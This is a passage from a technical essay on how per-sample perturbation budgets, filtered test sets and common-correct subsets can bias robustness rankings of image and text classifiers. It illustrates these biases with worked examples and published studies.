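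The normal model therefore only illustrates how large the gap could be. The 58 per cent figure at c = 0.9 depends less on the assumption of normality than the 92 per cent figure at c = 0.5. If the median ratio is 1, B survives on about half the pictures when c is just below 1, whatever the shape of the distribution. But its score at c = 0.5 depends on how often B's distance is less than half of A's. The result for A requires no assumption about the distribution.

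### When two models find the same pictures hard

The handicap is smaller if B's distances rise and fall with A's. A third model, C, has the same eight distances as B, but its smallest is on the picture where A's is smallest, its next smallest is on the picture where A's is next smallest, and so on.

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
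| B | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

B and C have the same clean accuracy, the same average distance and the same robust accuracy at every fixed budget. But when each picture's budget is 0.9 times A's distance, B scores 3/7 and C scores 6/7 on the seven pictures that A classifies correctly. C fails only on picture 5, where its distance of 9 equals the budget.

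In the formula for s, this corresponds to a higher ρ. If both models have a σ of 0.5, s is 0.5 × √(2(1 − ρ)). For an equally robust model, the scores in per cent are:

| Correlation with the reference (ρ) | s | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 | c = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 84 | 56 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 92 | 58 | 42 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 100 | 68 | 33 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 100 | 93 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

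The last row matches the reference's own scores, because with m = 1 and s = 0 the two models have the same distance on every picture. At a correlation of c = 0.9, an equally robust model still scores 32 points below the reference. The correlations in Bosman and colleagues' study were lower, averaging 0.55 on training pictures and 0.39 on test pictures.

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, call a picture "universally attackable" if its smallest successful perturbation is below a strict threshold for all the models under consideration. On such a picture, the budget from A and B's distance are both small, but B survives only if its distance is larger than the budget. If A's distance is 2 and B's is 1.5, for example, c = 0.9 gives a budget of 1.8, and B fails.

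### Comparing two models when neither is the reference

If the evaluator leaves A out of the ranking and compares only B and C under A's budgets, neither score is fixed in advance, and both models are tested with the same budget on each picture. If B's distance is at least as large as C's on every picture, B can't score lower than C, whatever A's budgets are. In the normal model, the ranking is also correct if B and C have the same s relative to A, because the one with the larger median ratio then always scores higher.

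But the example above shows that the comparison can still mislead. B and C have the same list of distances in a different order, yet C scores twice as high. The budgets are small where A is weak and large where A is strong, so a model scores higher when its large distances fall on the same pictures as A's. On picture 1, B's distance is 6 and C's is 3, but the budget is only 1.8, so both pass and B gains nothing from its extra robustness. On picture 6, the budget is 10.8, so C passes with a distance of 12 while B fails with 9.

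Choosing another reference can reverse the result. Suppose the new reference has the same eight distances as A, but arranged in the same rank order as B's: 5, 2, 8, 4, 12, 10, 0 and 6 on pictures 1 to 8. The new reference is exactly as robust as A at every fixed budget. If each picture's budget is 0.9 times the new reference's distance, B scores 6/7 and C scores 3/7 on the seven pictures the new reference classifies correctly.

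Under the normal model, two models that are both as robust as the reference (m = 1) can get different scores if they differ in s. With s = 0.3 and s = 0.6, they score 64 and 57 per cent at c = 0.9. At c = 0.5 they score 99 and 88 per cent, and the model with the larger s would need twice the reference's median distance to match the other's score. At c = 1.1 the order reverses, and they score 38 and 44 per cent. In general, a smaller s raises a model's score if its median ratio is above c and lowers it if the median ratio is below c.

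A model may have a small s because it resembles the reference model. Bosman and colleagues found that networks with similar architectures tended to have more strongly correlated distances. The highest correlation, 0.82, was between relu_6_100 and relu_6_200. A network with a very different architecture tended to correlate less with all the others. They caution that all 12 networks were trained similarly, so the pattern may not hold for similar architectures trained differently. The spread of a model's own distances also affects s, so a small s alone does not show that two models are alike.

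In related earlier work, adversarial images transferred better between models that resembled each other. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reports that images constructed to fool one digit classifier remained hard for classifiers with different settings. They also fooled classifiers trained on entirely separate pictures, but considerably less effectively. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) tested eight deep networks on ImageNet and found that adversarial images mostly transferred between networks with similar structures.

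Resembling the source model is a disadvantage in those transfer tests but usually an advantage under per-sample budgets with c below 1. In both cases, a model that closely resembles the source tends towards the result that the evaluator's procedure has already fixed for the source. A transferred image has already fooled the source, so a similar model is likely to fail as well. With c below 1, the budget is smaller than the distance for the reference model, which is the source here, so no perturbation within the budget can fool the reference, and a similar model is more likely to survive.

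## What evidence shows that building a test around one model changes the ranking?

There seems to be no published experiment that directly tests how much the choice of reference model changes rankings. A simple experiment could do this by measuring several models' distances on the same pictures, taking the budgets from each model in turn, and comparing the resulting rankings. Researchers may have had little reason to run it, since published rankings usually apply one budget to every model. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026), for example, regards models as fairly rankable when a single evaluation fixes the norm, budget, attack settings, inputs and scoring rule for all of them.

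The available evidence comes from related designs, in which one model's behaviour determines either which items a test contains or which altered images other models are tested on.

### Adversarial sparsity

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How many perturbations break this model?*, let the set of test pictures differ from model to model. They note that robust accuracy measures whether a successful change exists within the budget, not how many exist. A defence that eliminated 99 per cent of the successful changes around every picture would still score zero, the same as no defence. They therefore call robust accuracy biased towards defences that protect some pictures completely and against those that protect every picture partially, a bias that does not depend on a reference model.

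Their alternative, adversarial sparsity, measures how hard it is to find a successful change when the attacker may search only some of the permitted ones. For an ℓ2 budget, they draw a random direction and find the smallest angle α such that some change of length ε within α of that direction fools the model. They average α over 100 random directions. If successful changes are rare, the nearest one is usually far from a random direction, so the average angle is large. For an ℓ∞ budget, they start from a random change that moves every number in the image up or down by the full ε, and count how many of those moves the attacker must be free to reverse to fool the model.

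Sparsity can distinguish models with the same robust accuracy. An undefended ResNet-18 and several weak defences all had zero robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The undefended network had a sparsity of 0.176 radians, compared with 0.147 for a defence that smooths the image and 0.184 for one that randomly alters it.

Olivier and Raj use the same radius for every picture and model, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, so their budget isn't set per sample. But they average each model's sparsity over the first 100 test pictures on which that model is vulnerable. Among adversarially trained models, larger networks tended to have higher robust accuracy and lower sparsity. Olivier and Raj suggest that the extra capacity makes a network fully robust on pictures where successful changes were already rare. Those pictures then drop out of the average, which can fall even if the network is no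 more vulnerable on any picture.

Two adversarially trained ImageNet models illustrate this at an ℓ2 budget of 1. ResNet-18 has 39.5 per cent robust accuracy and a sparsity of 0.426, while ResNet-50 has 53.4 per cent and 0.415. The less robust network scores slightly higher on sparsity, although a gap of 0.011 could easily be chance with 100 pictures per model. Olivier and Raj also mention another convention, which assigns the maximum angle, π/2 or about 1.57, to every picture on which a model is robust. If we apply it here and assume that the remaining pictures have the reported average, the scores become about 0.88 for ResNet-18 and 1.03 for ResNet-50. The order reverses because the second average includes the pictures on which each model is robust, and ResNet-50 has more of them.

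They also found that an undefended model's sparsity on a picture predicted, with a precision of 67 per cent, whether an adversarially trained model would classify that picture correctly. This suggests that some of the same pictures are hard for quite different models. Such overlap would reduce the handicap that a reference model's budgets impose on other models, but at 67 per cent precision, the hard pictures could still differ considerably from model to model.

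### Test sets filtered by a language model

The best evidence that a ranking depends on the model used to build the test comes from language models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built many versions of the same tests, each around a different model, and compared the resulting rankings.

Phang and colleagues used four English-language test sets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The researchers took 18 models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa, that had already been trained on large amounts of general text, and trained them further for each task. Each model served in turn as the adversary, the model whose behaviour determines which items stay in the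 test.

The filtering algorithm, AFLite, removes items that are easy for the adversary. Phang and colleagues first gave the adversary a small amount of training on the task and recorded the list of numbers it uses to represent each item. AFLite then trains many simple classifiers on those numbers, each on a different random part of the training data. If more than a set share of the classifiers answer a test item correctly, AFLite deletes the item. It repeats this until a round deletes few or no items. Phang and colleagues then scored separately trained copies of all 18 models on the tests filtered with each adversary.

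Stronger adversaries produced harder tests. Most models score between 80 and 90 per cent on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45 per cent on the examples left after filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa. Guessing would give about 33 per cent.

The order of the models also changed with the adversary, even when Phang and colleagues ignored cases where a model faced a test filtered by a copy of itself. Strong adversaries distorted the order most on MNLI and SNLI. On the other two tests, the stronger models still tended to rank higher, but their exact order varied.

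Part of the change in ranking is noise. Phang and colleagues point out that all the models score between about 35 and 45 per cent on the most heavily filtered versions of MNLI and SNLI, so a few more correct answers can move a model several places. The full tests don't separate most of the models any better. Without the weakest model, the other 17 score between 79.3 and 90.8 per cent on the full MNLI test and between 87.2 and 93.1 per cent on the full SNLI test. The filtered scores are also less precise, which is the larger problem. For the same number of items, the standard error of a score near 40 per cent is about 1.6 times that of a score near 90 per cent. In most cases AFLite also deletes more than half of the items, which increases the standard error by at least another factor of 1.4 and makes the filtered scores less than half as precise as the originals.

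Phang and colleagues compared each adversary's rank on the full test with its rank on the test filtered by the same pretrained model. Almost all the adversaries fell, typically by several places, and none rose. Noise doesn't explain this. If only chance were at work, weak models would tend to rise, because a model at the bottom can't fall any further. Filtering a test with a model therefore puts that model at a disadvantage, even though the copy that took the test was trained separately from the copy that filtered it.

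AFLite also tended to keep items on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each item in the MNLI and SNLI tests, and an item stayed in the original data if at least three agreed. Agreement was consistently high among the items AFLite deleted in its first round. It was lower among the items AFLite kept, and fell further as the adversary became stronger. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the disputed items are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. If an item is mislabelled, a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong, so some of the change in the ranking may reflect labelling errors.

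### Questions that people wrote to fool a model

Another way to build a test around a model is to ask people to write questions that it answers wrongly. Phang and colleagues tested their models on two existing collections of such questions. One of them, ANLI, uses the same task as MNLI. Its writers tried to fool BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. About half of the models scored at chance level on the first round. On the later rounds, most models did so, apart from the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-Large, the target of those rounds, scored markedly below chance.

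Writers created the reading-comprehension questions in AdversarialQA to fool three models in turn. The questions were harder for every model, and slightly harder still for the targeted one. This evidence is much more limited than the filtering results, because only BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large were both targeted and tested. Phang and colleagues recommend against using the targeted model to measure the difficulty of such a test.

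In a short workshop version of the study, Phang and colleagues (2022) added TextFooler, an attack that rewords existing items. This is closer to an adversarial attack on an image, because it changes items instead of only selecting them. They report that all three methods can make rankings unstable and highly sensitive to the choice of adversary, but the published abstract gives no numbers.

The 2021 experiments used models with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, nearly all designed to classify text rather than generate it. They show that the effect can occur, but its size may be quite different for current models.

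### Photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies

ImageNet-A is an image test built around one type of network. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) set out to collect unaltered photographs that people recognise easily and classifiers don't. They downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes and ran ten crops of each through two ResNet-50 networks, one fine-tuned for those classes and one not. They discarded a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15 per cent. They then limited how often any one confusion could appear, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a lynx, and selected clear pictures by hand.

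The ResNet-50 filter cut 81,413 dragonfly photographs to 8,925, and the limit on repeated confusions cut those to 1,452. The team chose 80 of the remaining photographs by hand. The finished test has 7,500 photographs in total. The two filtering networks score zero on it by construction, at least when tested on the same ten crops.

DenseNet-121, which was not used to filter the pictures, also gets only about 2 per cent of them right, although ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90 per cent on normal photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that image classifiers share weaknesses, which is reasonable because pictures that fool one network fool many others. They estimate that people classify about 90 per cent of the pictures correctly, so bad labels are unlikely to explain the low scores.

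Better networks score higher on ImageNet-A. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) reports 10.2 per cent for a large network trained on ImageNet alone and 61.0 per cent for the largest of the networks trained on Instagram pictures. But the filtering network, ResNet-50, affected these results too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compares accuracy on ImageNet-A with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and finds that the curve bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. It attributes most of this bend to the filtering, and measures a model's robustness on ImageNet-A with a separate formula on each side of it. If Hendrycks and colleagues had filtered with a stronger network, the bend would presumably have appeared at a higher accuracy.

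### How far do these results apply to budgets?

Suppose models A and B are each 90 per cent accurate on the same 1,000 pictures, and 40 of the 100 pictures that each misclassifies are the same. If an evaluator builds a test from A's errors, A scores zero and B scores 60 per cent. If the test consists of B's errors, the scores are reversed.

Per-sample budgets taken from A likewise give A a score of zero when the scaling factor c is above 1. Budgets with c below 1 favour A, but none of the filtered tests has a counterpart to these, because their designers wanted hard items and so kept the ones the adversary got wrong.

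The size of the effect doesn't carry over to per-sample budgets. AFLite and the ImageNet-A filter choose which items to count, whereas a budget rule can keep every picture and vary how much an attacker may change each one. A budget rule therefore needn't concentrate the test on disputed labels or shrink it, as filtering can. Those two effects of filtering may account for some of the instability that Phang and colleagues found. A model that fell five places after AFLite filtering might fall more or less under budgets with c above 1.

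### Showing one model's adversarial images to another

Transfer tests are closer to per-sample budgets in that the source model can determine the size of each change. If an evaluator runs a minimum-norm attack on model A and tests model B on the resulting images, each image differs from the original by about d_A(x). But A also determines the direction of the change, so the attack doesn't search for B's weak points.

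If B's distance is larger than the size of the change, B must survive. But B may also survive a change in A's direction and still fail under a smaller change in another direction. B's survival rate in a transfer test is therefore at least as high as its robust accuracy against an attacker who can search for any change of the same size, and it may be much higher.

For two linear classifiers and ℓ2 changes, we can calculate the difference exactly. Each classifier's boundary is flat, and the shortest route to it runs at a right angle to the boundary. Let θ be the angle between A's shortest route and B's. A change of length d_A(x) along A's route brings the picture closer to B's boundary by only d_A(x) × cos θ, so B fails if

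d_A(x) × cos θ ≥ d_B(x)

Suppose A's distance is 4, B's is 3 and θ is 60 degrees. The transferred change moves the picture only 2 units closer to B's boundary, so B passes the transfer test. An attacker who targeted B directly would need a change of only 3, which is within a budget of 4. At this angle, B fails the transfer test only if its distance is at most half of A's.

Two random directions in an image with 3,072 numbers are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.02 in magnitude. If the two classifiers were that unrelated, almost no transferred change would alter B's prediction unless B's distance was less than about 2 per cent of A's. Trained networks are nonlinear and related to each other, but this explains how B can do well on A's images while being less robust than A.

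Measured transfer rates for minimum-norm examples are low, as this argument suggests. *TREND* (2020) reports rates of about 1.5 to 16 per cent for DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the model as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. If an evaluator ranked models on such images, the source model would come last with a score of zero, and the others would keep most of their clean accuracy whether they were robust or not. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) also reports that attacks seeking the smallest imperceptible change transfer less well, partly because the source and target have different decision boundaries. Attacks with a fixed ℓ∞ radius often need a large budget to transfer satisfactorily.

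A high survival rate may also mean only that a model differs from the source model. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) finds that adversarial examples tend to transfer less well when the test covers a variety of architectures.

The number of successful transfers also depends on clean accuracy. *TREND* notes that a more accurate source yields more adversarial images, and that more of them transfer to a more accurate target. This is likely because an image counts as a successful transfer only if the target classified the original correctly. A ranking by raw counts would then penalise a model for classifying more images correctly before the attack.

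The choice of source images can also have a large effect. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) examined 173,542 adversarial examples that had transferred between models. Ordinary noise alone changed the label that at least one model gave to about half of the source images (9,615). Adversarial examples made from these images also transferred unusually well, so an evaluator who includes many of them will measure a higher transfer rate with the same models and the same attack.

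## What changes when only samples that all models classify correctly are kept?

A model can fail on a picture in two ways. It may misclassify the picture before any attack, in which case d(x) is zero, or it may start with the right answer and lose it to a change within the budget. Its shortfall from a perfect score is the sum of the two:

1 − robust accuracy = share with d(x) = 0 + share with 0 < d(x) ≤ ε(x)

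Keeping only the samples that all models classify correctly makes the first term zero for every model. The second term remains, and it contains the bias caused by a reference model's budgets.

In the eight-picture example, A misclassifies picture 8 and B misclassifies picture 7 without any attack, so the common-correct subset is pictures 1 to 6. With budgets of 0.9 times A's distances, the attack makes B misclassify pictures 2, 4 and 6 but causes no new errors in A. On the subset, A therefore scores 6/6 and B scores 3/6. Setting the budgets from B's distances instead reverses these scores.

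Keeping only samples that all models classify correctly can't remove the bias, because A's perfect score doesn't depend on B's errors. It may not even reduce the bias much. In the earlier estimate, where B is as robust as A and c = 0.9, removing B's clean errors raises its score from about 52 to 58 per cent. A still scores 100, so 42 of the 48 points between them remain.

Keeping only these samples further favors the reference model, A. On the full set, B could still outperform A through its clean accuracy on pictures that A misclassifies. The common-correct subset contains no such pictures, so no model can outperform A when c is below 1.

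### The case for restricting the test

The restriction is more useful under a fixed budget. At 5/255, B still classifies five of the eight pictures correctly, and A classifies four. On the six pictures that both models classified correctly before the attack, they tie at four each, because A had already misclassified B's extra picture. The restricted test therefore separates a difference in clean accuracy from a difference in how easily an attacker can fool the models.

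In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues cite an argument for excluding images that the model already misclassifies. Attacks on these images succeed by default, so they provide no information about a defence.

An evaluator could instead drop only each model's own errors, dividing the number of pictures it classifies correctly under attack by the number it classified correctly before. This can change a ranking. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for several ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 pictures, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. An XCiT-S12 classifies 745 pictures correctly before the attack and 431 under AutoAttack, while a WideResNet-50-2 classifies 696 and 424 correctly. XCiT-S12 leads by seven pictures on the full set, but its accuracy under attack on the pictures it originally classified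 correctly is only 58 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the WideResNet.

These two percentages cover different pictures. XCiT-S12 correctly classifies at least 49 pictures that the WideResNet gets wrong. If those pictures are hard, XCiT-S12 will probably misclassify many of them under attack, and its percentage will be lower because it was more accurate before the attack. The common-correct subset would prevent this, because both networks would be tested on the same pictures. The published totals imply that both networks correctly classify at least 441 of the same pictures, but not how many of those each network still gets right under attack.

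Dividing by clean accuracy also doesn't guarantee a score unrelated to accuracy. *Robust Onion* (2026) compares object detectors by dividing their accuracy on noisy images by their accuracy on the originals. It calls this ratio independent of absolute performance, but its own measurements show a roughly linear relationship between the ratio and accuracy. More accurate detectors may really cope better with noise, but an evaluator can't assume that the division has removed the effect of accuracy from the comparison.

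### An early use and a recent one

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tried both kinds of exclusion. They attacked 18 ImageNet networks using 1,000 randomly chosen images, leaving out the images each network already misclassified. The six networks with the best trade-offs between accuracy and robustness ranged from AlexNet, at 56.9 per cent accuracy, to NASNet, at 82.7 per cent. Smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate of these six, and the size of the change fell linearly as the logarithm of the error rate fell.

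Su and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on the 327 pictures that all 18 networks classified correctly, and report that the trends and conclusions were consistent. This provides some reassurance that their main result didn't come from testing different networks on different pictures. But the main analysis had already excluded misclassified pictures, so the check doesn't show how rankings change when errors on unperturbed pictures count. Individual networks can also change rank without altering the trend across all of them.

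*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* uses the common-correct subset to produce a reference ranking. It proposes Structural Gradient Alignment, a score that estimates robustness without running an attack. The score compares the parts of an image that contain visible structure with the parts where small changes would most affect the model's output. To get a ranking from real attacks for checking the score, the researchers ran 50 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves an image in the direction that increases the model's error and pulls it back inside the budget.

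They did this separately for four groups of models. In each group they started with 1,000 samples and kept those that every model in the group handled correctly:

| Group | Models | Samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, ℓ2 attack | 13 | 611 |
| Image classifiers, ℓ∞ attack | 14 | 639 |
| Classifiers that match images to text | 7 | 513 |
| Models that answer questions about images | 5 | 686 |

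All models in a group had the same fixed budget (2 for the ℓ2 group and 8/255 for the others), so no reference model biases the scores.

For the 14 image classifiers under ℓ∞ attack, RobustBench provides AutoAttack scores that count every image. The ranking by these scores agrees with the ranking on the common-correct subset for 88 of the 91 pairs of models. In one of the other three pairs, a Swin-B network leads a WideResNet-50-2 on RobustBench by 38.30 to 38.14 per cent, helped by its higher clean accuracy (74.7 per cent compared with 68.5). If we divide the scores by clean accuracy, the WideResNet leads by 56 to 51 per cent. It also leads on the common-correct subset, by 28 to 19 per cent.

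Clean accuracy probably contributes to that reversal, but it may not be the only cause. The subset test also used a different attack and a budget of 8/255, twice the RobustBench budget. Dividing the RobustBench scores by clean accuracy doesn't reverse the order in the other two pairs, so the larger budget or the different attack more likely explains those reversals. These figures aren't enough to tell how many pairs would have swapped if only the choice of images had changed.

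### When the subset reverses a ranking

To isolate the effect of which pictures are kept, suppose models D and E are tested on 100 pictures with the same fixed perturbation budget. D is more accurate on unperturbed pictures, but E is harder to fool on the pictures that both classify correctly.

| Before the attack | Pictures | D still correct under attack | E still correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
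| Both correct | 60 | 36 | 42 |
| Only D correct | 25 | 12 | 0 |
| Only E correct | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither correct | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 48 | 44 |

D leads E by 48 to 44 per cent across the full set of 100 pictures, but E leads by 70 to 60 per cent on the 60 that all models classify correctly. The ranking reverses because E stays correct under attack on six more pictures than D inside this subset, while D stays correct on ten more outside it.

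Both rankings are valid, but they measure different things. Someone choosing a classifier for use under attack would want D, because a wrong answer does the same damage whether or not an attacker caused it. A researcher who wants to know which training method makes correct answers harder to change would compare results on the 60 shared pictures and prefer E.

The subset scores don't reflect that E misclassifies 35 of the 100 pictures without any attack, while D misclassifies only 15. This matters particularly for robust models, because they often lose clean accuracy, and some lose much more than others. *VanillaBench* (2026) matched 41 robust models with standard networks of the same architecture. The robust models were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on average, with losses ranging from about 2 to 16 points. On a common-correct subset, all of those models would have 100 per cent clean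 accuracy.

The restriction also makes both models look more robust in absolute terms. D's score rises from 48 to 60 per cent. Of that rise, 8.5 points come from dropping the pictures that D itself misclassifies, since 48 is 56.5 per cent of 85. The other 3.5 points come from dropping the 25 pictures that only D classifies correctly. The example assumes that these pictures are also harder for D, so that it classifies fewer than half of them correctly under attack. A reader who compared D's 60 per cent with another model's score on a full test set would overestimate D.

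### Adding a model changes the test

The set of samples that all models classify correctly depends on which models are compared. Adding a model either leaves this set unchanged or removes samples from it, and removing samples can change the relative ranking of two models already in the comparison.

Suppose an evaluator adds a model F that classifies only 40 of the 60 shared pictures correctly. On those 40, D stays correct under attack on 30 and E on 29, so D now leads by 75 to 72.5 per cent. On the 20 excluded pictures, D had stayed correct on 6 and E on 13. E's earlier lead came entirely from pictures that F misclassifies, so adding F reverses the ranking even though neither D nor E has changed.

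Inaccurate models shrink the subset most, because it can never contain more pictures than the least accurate model gets right. In Su and colleagues' study, that model was a very small MobileNet with an ImageNet accuracy of 41.5 per cent. Without it, the subset might have been considerably larger than 327 pictures. A model can shrink the subset even if its place in the ranking was never in doubt. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* includes an undefended ResNet-50 in both groups of image classifiers, where it scores zero under attack. Every picture that the ResNet-50 misclassified still dropped out of the test for the other models.

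A smaller subset gives less precise scores. If a model keeps a share p of n randomly sampled pictures, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which is largest at p = 0.5. With 1,000 pictures that maximum is 1.6 percentage points, and with 327 it is 2.8. With the 639 pictures in the ℓ∞ group it is 2.0 points. The models in 12th and 13th place in that group scored 18.78 and 18.62 per cent, which corresponds to 120 and 119 pictures. A single picture separates them, so their order means very little. Because all the models face the same pictures, a paired test can compare two of them more precisely than these standard errors suggest, but it can't recover information from pictures that the evaluator threw away.

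### How far do models find the same pictures hard?

Keeping only the samples that all models classify correctly leaves a subset of pictures that are evidently easy for all of them. Su and colleagues' 18 networks all classified 327 of 1,000 pictures correctly. If the networks made their errors independently, we would expect only about two, since their published accuracies multiply to about 0.002, and the subset would be almost useless for such a large group.

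Correct classification by several models is a weak sign that a photograph will withstand an attack. Pestana and colleagues searched Flickr for 1,000 photographs of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and kept 434,337 that three networks all classified correctly. They attacked each one with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. Only 15,554 photographs (3.6 per cent) were still classified correctly by all three networks. The low figure is unsurprising because the networks had no defence.

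The 15,554 photographs were also harder to attack on other networks. Pestana and colleagues tested MobileNet, ShuffleNet and MnasNet, none of which had helped to select the photographs. These are the accuracies, in per cent, under PGD:

| Network | Comparison photographs, ε = 0.01 | Selected photographs, ε = 0.01 | Selected photographs, ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0 | 55.4 | 8.4 |
| ShuffleNet | 0 | 41.3 | 5.8 |
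| MnasNet | 0 | 57.9 | 8.6 |
| ResNet (used for selection) | 0 | 99.8 | 17.5 |
| DenseNet (used for selection) | 0 | 100 | 22.1 |

Resistance to attack carries over only partly to networks that played no part in the selection. Under attack at the budget used for selection, the two networks used to select the photographs still classify nearly all of them correctly, while the other three classify about half correctly. The selection itself gives the two networks this advantage, just as a reference model gains one when its own distances set the budgets. The advantage shrinks at the larger budget but doesn't disappear.

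Raina and Gales instead study the overlap by asking which pictures are easy to attack. They set the threshold for an attackable picture at an ℓ∞ change of 0.05, measured with a one-step attack. Using three networks, they trained a detector to predict which pictures would be attackable for a fourth, a Wide ResNet. One of their tests measured how well the detector could find pictures that were attackable for the Wide ResNet but not for the other three.

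The detector could hardly find any pictures that were attackable for the Wide ResNet alone. Its best F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of targets it finds, was 0.006 on CIFAR-10 and 0.018 on CIFAR-100. These scores limit how many such pictures can exist, because the best detector must do at least as well as one that flags every picture. Flagging every picture gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of pictures that are targets, so p is at most about 0.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 per cent on CIFAR-100. By comparison, if each picture had an independent 50 per cent chance of being attackable for each of the four networks, about 6 per cent of pictures would be attackable for the Wide ResNet alone.

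The four networks thus share most of their weak points, at least at this threshold. But all four were trained conventionally, and the rather loose threshold makes agreement easier.

When models find the same pictures hard, keeping only the common-correct subset mainly raises every model's score. If F's errors remove pictures that are hard for both D and E, both scores go up and their order may well stay the same. The order is more likely to change when F's errors remove pictures that are hard for D but easy for E, as in the example above. How often this happens among adversarially trained models is unknown, since the studies of shared difficulty by Pestana and colleagues and by Raina and Gales used undefended models.

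### Choosing pictures so that one method wins

The common-correct rule selects images by the models' predictions before the attack. An evaluator who instead selects images by the predictions after the attack can make almost any method look best. Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019) did this deliberately in *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense* to show how easy it is.

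In one study, researchers started with 39,156 ImageNet pictures that a single network, ResNet-152, classified correctly. They attacked the network with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, then smoothed each altered picture to try to remove the attacker's changes before the network classified it again. They compared a mean filter, which replaces each pixel with the average of those around it, with anisotropic diffusion and bilateral filters, which are designed to smooth a picture while preserving its edges.

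For each filter, Tang and colleagues took the pictures that the network classified correctly after smoothing and ranked them by the network's confidence. They kept more than 20,000 of the most confident ones, and tested all three filters on them. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Pictures chosen to favour | Anisotropic diffusion | Bilateral filter | Mean filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anisotropic diffusion | 100 | 88.5 | 93.8 |
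| Bilateral filter | 92.8 | 100 | 93.8 |
| Mean filter | 93.6 | 89.3 | 100 |

Each filter leads by more than six points on the pictures chosen for it, although the network, attack and filters are the same in every row. With anisotropic diffusion, the network classified 72.2 per cent of the full set correctly, or about 28,000 pictures, so Tang and colleagues had plenty of successes to choose from.

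This kind of selection is therefore possible even with a large test set in which the network classifies every picture correctly before the attack, as it did for all 39,156 pictures. Pestana and colleagues say that some papers on defences have hand-picked clean pictures and reported accuracies near 100 per cent.

The accuracies in the table don't show that smoothing is a good defence, because the attack targeted ResNet-152 without a filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for changes that survive it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined a related group of defences, which run an optimisation while the model is in use. Under careful evaluation, none significantly improved on static defences, and some weakened the model they were meant to protect.

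The common-correct rule is much harder to abuse than selection after the attack, because it applies the same condition to every model and does not depend on the attack's results. But the evaluator still chooses the models and the starting images, and even randomly chosen sets of images can give different results if enough sets are drawn. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* drew 1,000 images at random from a pool of 19,025 and repeated this 10,000 times. The share of PGD examples that transferred from one vision transformer to a larger one ranged from 61.7 to 74.0 per cent, with an average of 67.2.

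Chance alone would produce most of this range. With 1,000 pictures, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and the most extreme of 10,000 draws should lie nearly four standard errors from the average. A single draw will rarely be far off, but an evaluator who makes many draws and reports the most convenient one can move the result by several points in either direction. It is therefore safer to fix the list of models and the starting pictures before running any attack.

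### What to report with a subset score

The size of the subset, each model's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy on all the pictures should appear beside the subset score. For D and E, this takes one small table:

| Model | Clean accuracy, all 100 pictures | Robust accuracy, all 100 pictures | Robust accuracy, 60 shared pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 85% | 48% | 60% |
| E | 65% | 44% | 70% |

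Readers can see that the ranking depends on the choice of pictures, and that E's advantage on the shared pictures comes with 20 more errors on clean pictures. The evaluator also needs to list the models that determined the subset, because different models would have produced a different one. If the evaluator publishes each model's result on every picture, others can add a model later and recalculate all the scores on the new subset.

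*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) studies the path that an attack takes from each original input, but only for inputs that the model classifies correctly. It measures robust accuracy on all the test inputs and reports it beside clean accuracy.

When the budgets come from a reference model, however, a reader may miss the bias even with full reporting. In the eight-picture example, A and B both have a clean accuracy of 7/8. A's robust accuracy is 7/8 on all the pictures and 6/6 on the subset, while B's is 4/8 and 3/6. A's wide lead on both sets looks like strong evidence that it is more robust. The only warning sign in these figures is that A's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy.

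## Can a shared budget or the whole robustness curve replace per-sample budgets?

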